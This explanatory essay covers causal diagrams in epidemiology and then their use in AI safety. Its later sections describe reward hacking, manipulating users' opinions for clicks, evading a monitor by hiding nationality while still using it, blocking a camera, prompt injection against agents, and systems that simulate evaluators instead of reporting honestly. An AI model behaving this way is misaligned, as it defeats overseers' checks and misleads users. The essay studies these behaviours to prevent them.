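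The median diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables allow up to 66 arrows, so a diagram with 29 leaves out 37, and each omission is an assumption. Yet only 8 of the 144 articles with an available diagram cited evidence for any of their arrows. Tennant and colleagues recommend drawing an arrow between every pair of variables unless there is a strong reason not to, which would at least make researchers think about the omissions.

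More recent diagrams in prestigious journals have many of the same problems. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*.

| Finding | Diagrams |
|---|---|
| Adjustment in the study did not match the diagram | 39 of 72 |
| Study left out some of the diagram's confounders | 19 of 67 |
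| Study adjusted for variables the diagram did not call for | 23 of 72 |
| Researchers said they drew it at the design stage | 26 of 72 |
| Researchers cited published evidence for the arrows | 11 of 72 |
| Researchers reported consulting experts | 11 of 72 |
| Diagram showed a collider | 3 of 72 |

Of the 19 studies that left out confounders, 15 did so because of missing data, and their diagrams still showed readers which confounders remained uncontrolled. The 23 studies with extra variables are harder to excuse. Seven adjusted for variables that weren't in the diagram, and 16 for variables that were in it but weren't confounders. Some extra variables are harmless, such as those that affect only the outcome, but mediators are not. Deng and Du did not examine how the mismatches changed the studies' estimates, so the size of any bias is unknown.

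The scarcity of colliders may be the most worrying result. (Deng and Du presumably didn't count the outcome, which is a collider whenever both the exposure and a confounder affect it.) Researchers can usually think of confounders without a diagram, but their intuition fails with colliders, so that is where a diagram should help most. Since only 3 of the 72 diagrams show a collider, many researchers are probably using diagrams to present confounders they had already chosen.

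In the second audit, 15% of diagrams had cited evidence, compared with 6% in the first. This may not be progress, because Deng and Du looked only at leading journals, while Tennant and colleagues looked at 152 journals of all kinds.

### Inferring arrows from data

Some people hope to avoid these problems by inferring the arrows from the data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, presented this idea in *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012) on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning better (often called rationalists). He used a made-up survey of about 420,000 people that recorded whether they were overweight, whether they exercised and whether they had recently used Reddit.

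In the invented data, 28% of people who don't exercise are overweight, compared with 10% of those who do. The obvious explanation is that exercise keeps people thin. But Reddit users also exercise less than other people (32% compared with 41%), so if exercise affected weight, Reddit users should be heavier. They aren't: about 14% of overweight people use Reddit, and so do about 14% of everyone else. Yudkowsky concluded that exercise is a collider:

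weight → exercise ← internet use

On this diagram, being overweight and spending time online both make people exercise less, and exercise has no effect on weight.

The argument shows well how colliders orient arrows, but it needs more assumptions than the post makes clear. It assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. If time online reduced both exercise and snacking, its two effects on weight could cancel, and exercise might affect weight after all. The argument also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that a gene might cause both weight gain and inactivity, but considered this less likely because it is more complicated. But the gene would produce the same pattern of independencies, so the data can't show that weight affects exercise, even if they rule out the reverse.

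Commenters pointed out that weight and exercise can affect each other over time, and one suggested drawing separate nodes for each period. That diagram is more realistic, but the theory that exercise keeps people thin may still fail. If people's internet habits are stable, any lasting effect of exercise on weight should still make Reddit users heavier.

Another commenter corrected the post's suggestion that causal models and Bayesian networks are the same thing. A Bayesian network is a compact way to write a probability distribution, using the same kind of factors as in the toothbrushing example. In Yudkowsky's own example, a full table for 40 yes-or-no variables would need more than a trillion numbers. But the arrows needn't be causal. With two variables, such as earthquakes and recessions, the network can fit any data equally well whichever way the arrow points, so an arrow from recessions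 to earthquakes doesn't mean that recessions cause earthquakes. The network becomes causal only if we also claim that it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. The confusion persisted enough that a 2023 LessWrong post was titled *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*. The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt also wrote a tutorial sequence on causal inference for the site after Yudkowsky's post.

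### Do diagrams narrow causal reasoning?

Krieger and Davey Smith accept that diagrams are useful, but complain that epidemiologists have come to treat diagrams and hypothetical interventions as the whole of causal inference. They think this excludes causes that nobody can manipulate and discourages the search for better explanations. They would prefer researchers to compare rival explanations and favour the one that explains the most and gives the most detail about mechanism. They also recommend triangulation, which means testing a hypothesis with several kinds of study whose likely biases are unrelated.

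Krieger and Davey Smith's main example is pellagra, a disease that was common in orphanages in the American South in the early twentieth century. Some doctors thought that infected children brought it in, and others blamed contaminated corn. Joseph Goldberger proposed that the orphanages' diet lacked something, which later turned out to be niacin, or vitamin B3. This explained why the staff, who also ate other food, stayed healthy. Krieger and Davey Smith argue that the two older theories had the same variables with the arrows reversed, and that no diagram of either theory would have revealed Goldberger's.

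Daniel and colleagues reply that no arrows need reversing. They draw a single diagram in which poverty can lead to both infection and living in an orphanage, and living in an orphanage can cause pellagra through contaminated food, stress or vitamin deficiency. The diagram is good, but it includes vitamin deficiency only because Goldberger had already thought of it. Daniel and colleagues would agree, since they describe a diagram as the result of hard thinking, not a substitute for it. So the pellagra case is an argument against expecting diagrams to supply hypotheses, not against using them.

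Daniel and colleagues say that an intervention has to be reasonably well defined but needn't be feasible. For example, researchers have estimated how many deaths in intensive care would be avoided if no patient caught an infection in hospital, although nobody knows how to prevent every such infection. Race is difficult to treat as an intervention because, to say what would have happened to a white patient "had they been Afro-Caribbean", one must decide whether they would also have had different genes or a different upbringing. The effect of racism is easier to define, because one can imagine changing how other people perceive the patient's race. This answers one of Krieger and Davey Smith's main concerns, that the approach rules out the study of racism.

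Pearl (2018), in *Comments on “The Tale Wagged by the DAG”*, argued that combining evidence from different populations requires diagrams even in simple cases. That seems too strong. If several studies with unrelated biases agree, their agreement is evidence even without a diagram, and it is especially useful when the diagram might be wrong. Pearl also argued that diagrams minimize such errors because they make assumptions visible and easy to test. They do make assumptions easier to test, but none of the 234 articles reviewed by Tennant and colleagues reported doing so.

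### Gelman and the potential-outcomes school

In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) agreed with Pearl that statisticians often neglect where their assumptions come from. But he doubted that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", and objected to the book's description of statistics as blind to models. Pearl responded by asking whether anyone could make progress on causal problems without identification, which means working out whether the data can answer the question. Gelman had never claimed that they could, and pointed to three chapters on causal inference in a textbook he wrote with Jennifer Hill. He also accepted that Pearl's approach may be the best for many people.

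Gelman objects more specifically to algorithms that infer diagrams from data. In the problems Gelman has worked on, everything is connected to everything else, so there are no missing arrows to find. This is a serious problem for those algorithms, which depend on independencies between variables. It matters less for choosing an adjustment set, because even if every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, an analyst who knows their order and has measured all the common causes can adjust for everything that comes before the exposure.

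Gelman belongs to a tradition that describes causal effects with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Write A for treatment, with A = 1 for people who get it and A = 0 for people who don't. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually estimate an average. To do this from observational data they assume ignorability, which means that among people with the same covariates L, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes:

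A ⊥⊥ Y(a) | L, for a = 0 and a = 1

Wang and colleagues compare potential outcomes and causal diagrams using a job-training programme. Educated and motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. An analyst using potential outcomes would assume ignorability given education and motivation. An analyst using a diagram would draw arrows from both variables to enrolment and employment, and see that adjusting for them closes the backdoor paths. Both would make the same adjustment and get the same answer.

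The assumptions in a diagram are easier to judge. An expert on employment can say whether motivation affects enrolment, but few people can tell from the formula for ignorability whether adding another covariate would break it, as happens in M-bias. Analysts can also combine the two approaches by putting the potential outcomes into a modified diagram, called a single-world intervention graph, and then checking ignorability with d-separation.

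Potential outcomes have the advantage of letting researchers assume less. Ignorability concerns one treatment and one outcome. Pearl's structural equations, which make each variable a function of its parents and an error term, typically assume that interventions on every variable are well defined. Wang and colleagues give obesity as a classic case where this assumption fails. Diet, surgery and illness can all lower someone's weight, with different consequences for the heart, so do(obesity = 0) does not describe any one intervention. Gelman's review leaves the reasons for doubting the do-operator to earlier posts, but the problem with obesity is a good reason not to apply the operator to every node. Daniel and colleagues answer that an estimate for obesity can still describe the effect of a mixture of interventions, though they concede that this is of limited use for immediate policy decisions.

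Researchers can also use potential outcomes to ask what would have happened to a particular person. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who will win $10,000 if they correctly predict a coin flip, but who guesses heads and loses. On average, guessing tails instead of heads makes no difference. But given that this person guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won them $10,000. The answers to such questions depend on how the same person's two potential outcomes are related, which even a randomised trial can't reveal.

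## Using diagrams to find an AI system's incentives

A causal diagram can also include an agent that makes decisions, which lets researchers ask what the agent would gain by learning or changing something. This matters for AI because developers usually train a system to maximise a score, and the score may reward behaviour they did not intend. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed how to find some of these incentives from a diagram alone.

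A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal diagram with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are the quantities the agent is trained to maximize. No arrows leave a utility node. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected utility.

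People have drawn influence diagrams for decades, mostly to improve their own decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a trained system will do.

### Four incentives and their tests

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a blog post on the same ideas, give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water the lawn. He sees a weather forecast and whether the newspaper has come, and his utility is how green the grass is:

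weather → forecast → watering → grass

weather → grass

newspaper → watering

Two of the four tests start by deleting arrows from useless observations. An observation is useless if it is d-separated from the utility given the decision and the other observations. The newspaper is useless to Jones, so we delete the arrow from newspaper to watering.

| Incentive | Present when | Test | In the example |
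|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X would raise the best achievable utility | Add an arrow from X to the decision; X must not be a useless observation | Weather, forecast |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to changes in X | After the deletions, arrows lead from X to the decision | Weather, forecast |
| Value of control | Choosing how X behaves would raise the best achievable utility | After the deletions, arrows lead from X to the utility | Weather, forecast, grass |
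| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects utility through X | Arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility, or X is the utility itself | Grass |

The last two differ because Jones would benefit from controlling the weather but can't. The test for value of information applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, because the new arrow would otherwise create a loop.

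Whether a response incentive is good depends on the variable. An AI system should respond to its off switch, but a university may not want a program that predicts applicants' grades to respond to their race. Everitt and colleagues imagine such a program whose inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects grades. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so it is useless for predicting them. The school is useful, so race can affect the prediction through the path race → high school → predicted grade. Race therefore has a response incentive even though it is not one of the program's inputs.

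Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a response incentive on race exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race could change the prediction. Hiding the school from the program removes the incentive but presumably makes the predictions less accurate. It also gives race a new value of information, because the school had already provided everything about race that helped to predict grades. The redesign could therefore fail if another input is correlated with race.

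### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues' other main example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user. It sees a model of the user's original opinions, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Suppose users click on a calm post with probability 0.5, and the post doesn't change their opinions. They would click on a provocative post with probability 0.4 if their opinions stayed the same, but the post changes their opinions, which raises the probability to 0.7. A system rewarded for actual clicks will show the provocative post.

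The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive separates the part of this gain that comes through opinions. Let X_d be the value X would have if the decision were d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X had that value while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given some set of observations, there is a d for which

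E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by splitting the decision into two copies, one of which affects the world only through X. In the example, the optimal decision is to show the provocative post, which gets an expected 0.7 clicks. If the user saw that post but had the opinions that a calm post would have left them with, expected clicks would be 0.4. Because these figures differ, the system has an incentive to control opinions. With opinions as the mediator, switching from the calm post to the provocative one changes expected clicks by −0.1 directly and +0.3 through opinions, so the whole advantage of the provocative post comes from changing the user's opinions.

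The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks the user would have given if their opinions had not changed. The calm post now scores 0.5 and the provocative one 0.4, so the system shows the calm post. In the new diagram, arrows run to the utility from the posts and the original opinions, but not from the influenced opinions. This removes the path from the decision through influenced opinions to the utility. The direct path from posts to utility remains, so the system still has an incentive to choose posts that people like.

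Nobody observes how an unchanged user would have reacted. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines the reward by what users would click after seeing inert posts that don't change their preferences. This is a counterfactual, so experiments can't measure it without further assumptions. Carey cites work that makes one such set of assumptions and infers the counterfactual from gradual shifts in users' behaviour.

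Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. Suppose users with their original opinions would click on a third post with probability 0.6, and the post makes them more extreme. The redesigned system will show it and change their opinions as a side effect. Carey calls this an impact incentive. It is possible whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even if the variable does not affect the utility.

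Developers could instead penalise the system for changes in users' opinions. But the penalty adds an arrow from opinions to utility, which creates an instrumental control incentive, this time to keep opinions the same. Carey thinks this is appropriate if the developers want the system to resist outside influences, such as people who post extremist content. If they would rather let users discover new interests, they should remove the incentive and accept some drift.

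### What the tests prove

If a diagram fails the test for an incentive, the incentive is absent whatever numbers are used in the model. For instrumental control, the proof has two cases. If no path of arrows leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive.

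If a diagram passes, the proof shows only that some numbers would produce the incentive, and no test that uses only the diagram can show more. One can always construct such numbers by letting the decision be 0 or 1 and having each variable on the path copy the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, and setting X to the value it would have had under 0 reduces the utility to 0. In the recommender example, if users' opinions had no effect on their clicks, the path through opinions would still be in the diagram, but there would be no incentive.

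The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, because the path looks the same whether changing opinions raises the click rate by 30 percentage points or by 0.01. And an incentive to control opinions is not always an incentive to provoke users. If the provocative post got clicks only 45% of the time, the system would show the calm one, and it might still benefit from keeping users calm.

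Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis requires knowing the diagram, and that diagrams can't easily represent causal relationships that change over time. The diagram is easier to know in AI than in medicine because developers choose the system's inputs and reward, which tells them some of the arrows. They still have to work out the others, such as whether posts change opinions.

The analysis also assumes an optimal agent with a single decision. To apply it to several decisions, one can hold all but one fixed or treat the whole policy as one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that other policies may adapt when one changes, and that combining the decisions hides which one an incentive belongs to.

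Carey gives an example in which the incentives depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. A Q-learner learns to estimate the total future reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the reward, its action affects later reward through the next state, so there is an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, and the effect on the next state is a side effect. This seems the most serious problem for safety, because a developer could make an incentive disappear by redrawing the diagram, without changing the system or any harm it does.

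A response incentive on the off switch isn't enough for safety either. Carey notes that a system that always obeys the switch might still influence whether anyone presses it, or leave copies of itself running. Carey's guarantee that the system won't harm its overseer requires the system to be obedient and cautious, and the overseer to be vigilant.

### MONA

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions. Usually, an action gets credit for all the later rewards it leads to, so the system can learn to use early steps to make later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when the designers would not want the result. Their alternative, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how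 useful the action will be. The overseer gives the score without seeing what happens next.

In the diagram for ordinary training, each action affects the current state, each state affects the next, and every state affects a reward that counts as utility. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. In MONA's diagram, only the immediate reward and the approval score count as utility for an action, so the incentive remains on those two scores and the current state but disappears for everything later. The system could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

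Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The team ran each training method ten times. After about 500 training steps, models trained with the ordinary method typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, the model tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Models trained with MONA got lower scores in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

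In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The team generated the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinarily trained models scored higher than this, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in their summaries. Loans to English applicants should be rejected in this data, and the models had learned to describe these applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. MONA models scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the score fell sharply for the ordinary models and stayed about the same for MONA.

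Farquhar and colleagues say the ordinary models learned to evade the monitor. But in one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the models still hid nationality. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The penalty may therefore not have caused the hiding, though the change in nationality does show that the hidden information affected decisions.

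The third setting was a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the system to block the camera with one box and then push both in, while MONA taught it to push in just one.

The team also tried calculating approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and using its result. The hacking returned, as expected from the diagram, because this method restores a path from the action through later events to the utility.

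These results support the analysis, but the researchers designed the settings so that multi-step hacks would be rewarded, so they don't show how common such hacks are elsewhere. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers, and a system trained with it could still find a longer hack by accident. MONA also prevents systems from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

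### Language models that draw their own diagrams

In MONA, the researchers draw the diagram and don't give it to the system. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw a diagram of each task, consult it before acting and revise it as they learned more. For example, a model asked to forward the latest text message might include a utility node for privacy, then detect a verification code in the message and ask the user before sending it.

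On a benchmark of 4,050 cases of risky code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% with this method, 30.8% with a prompt that told it to put safety first, and 17.8% with a basic prompt. Harmful code ran successfully in 41.8% of cases with the diagrams, 54.2% with the safety prompt, and 69.9% with the basic prompt. On risky phone tasks, the model refused 80.0% when it could revise its diagram and 37.1% when it couldn't, because many dangers appeared only after it had started a task.

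The method costs about three times as much per action, so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning of any kind. The diagrams can also be wrong. When messages contained hidden malicious instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes. With the diagrams, Gemini resisted only 1 of 10 attacks and Qwen only 3 of 10. The guarantees of the graphical tests require a correct diagram, so they don't apply to this use of diagrams.

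### Why feedback cannot guarantee honesty

The incentive tests assume that a system pursues the utility in its diagram, but training might produce a system that pursues something else that happened to earn the same rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show why this is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to report what it knows.

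Here, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. Developers usually can't read a system's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Rewarding truthfulness looks like a good substitute, because a capable enough system with enough information will be truthful whenever it is honest.

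Developers can reward only what they can check. Suppose a system learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. In the diagram, the utility has arrows from the system's answer and the engineer's verdict, but none directly from the code's correctness. Training could produce a system that reports its own best guess, or it could produce what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer will say.

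Suppose the engineer never makes a mistake during training. The engineer's answer is then always the correct answer, so a capable system of either kind gets full marks. If the training method selects systems only by their behaviour in training, it could produce either one. Later, the system is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system reports the bug, and the simulator says that the code is correct. Adding training examples doesn't solve this if the engineer would still be wrong in some situations outside training.

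This resembles the problem of telling a chain from a fork, where both diagrams fit the data no matter how much one collects. The result is worse if the engineer does make mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs optimally under all changes in its environment is then an evaluation simulator, because answering honestly would lower its score. This second theorem needs further conditions, including that the system's answer affects only its utility.

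Some of the theorem's assumptions make the developers' task easier: the system and its developers share the same set of variables, questions have clear meanings, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world. Their failure would be little comfort, since honesty would then be harder even to define. The most important assumption is that training does not favour any system over others that behave equally well. Real training methods probably do favour some, for example those that are easier to learn, and this might make honesty more likely. The theorem shows that training is not guaranteed to produce an honest system, but it does not give the probability of a dishonest one.

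Developers might therefore do better with evidence other than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, but they do not offer a solution.
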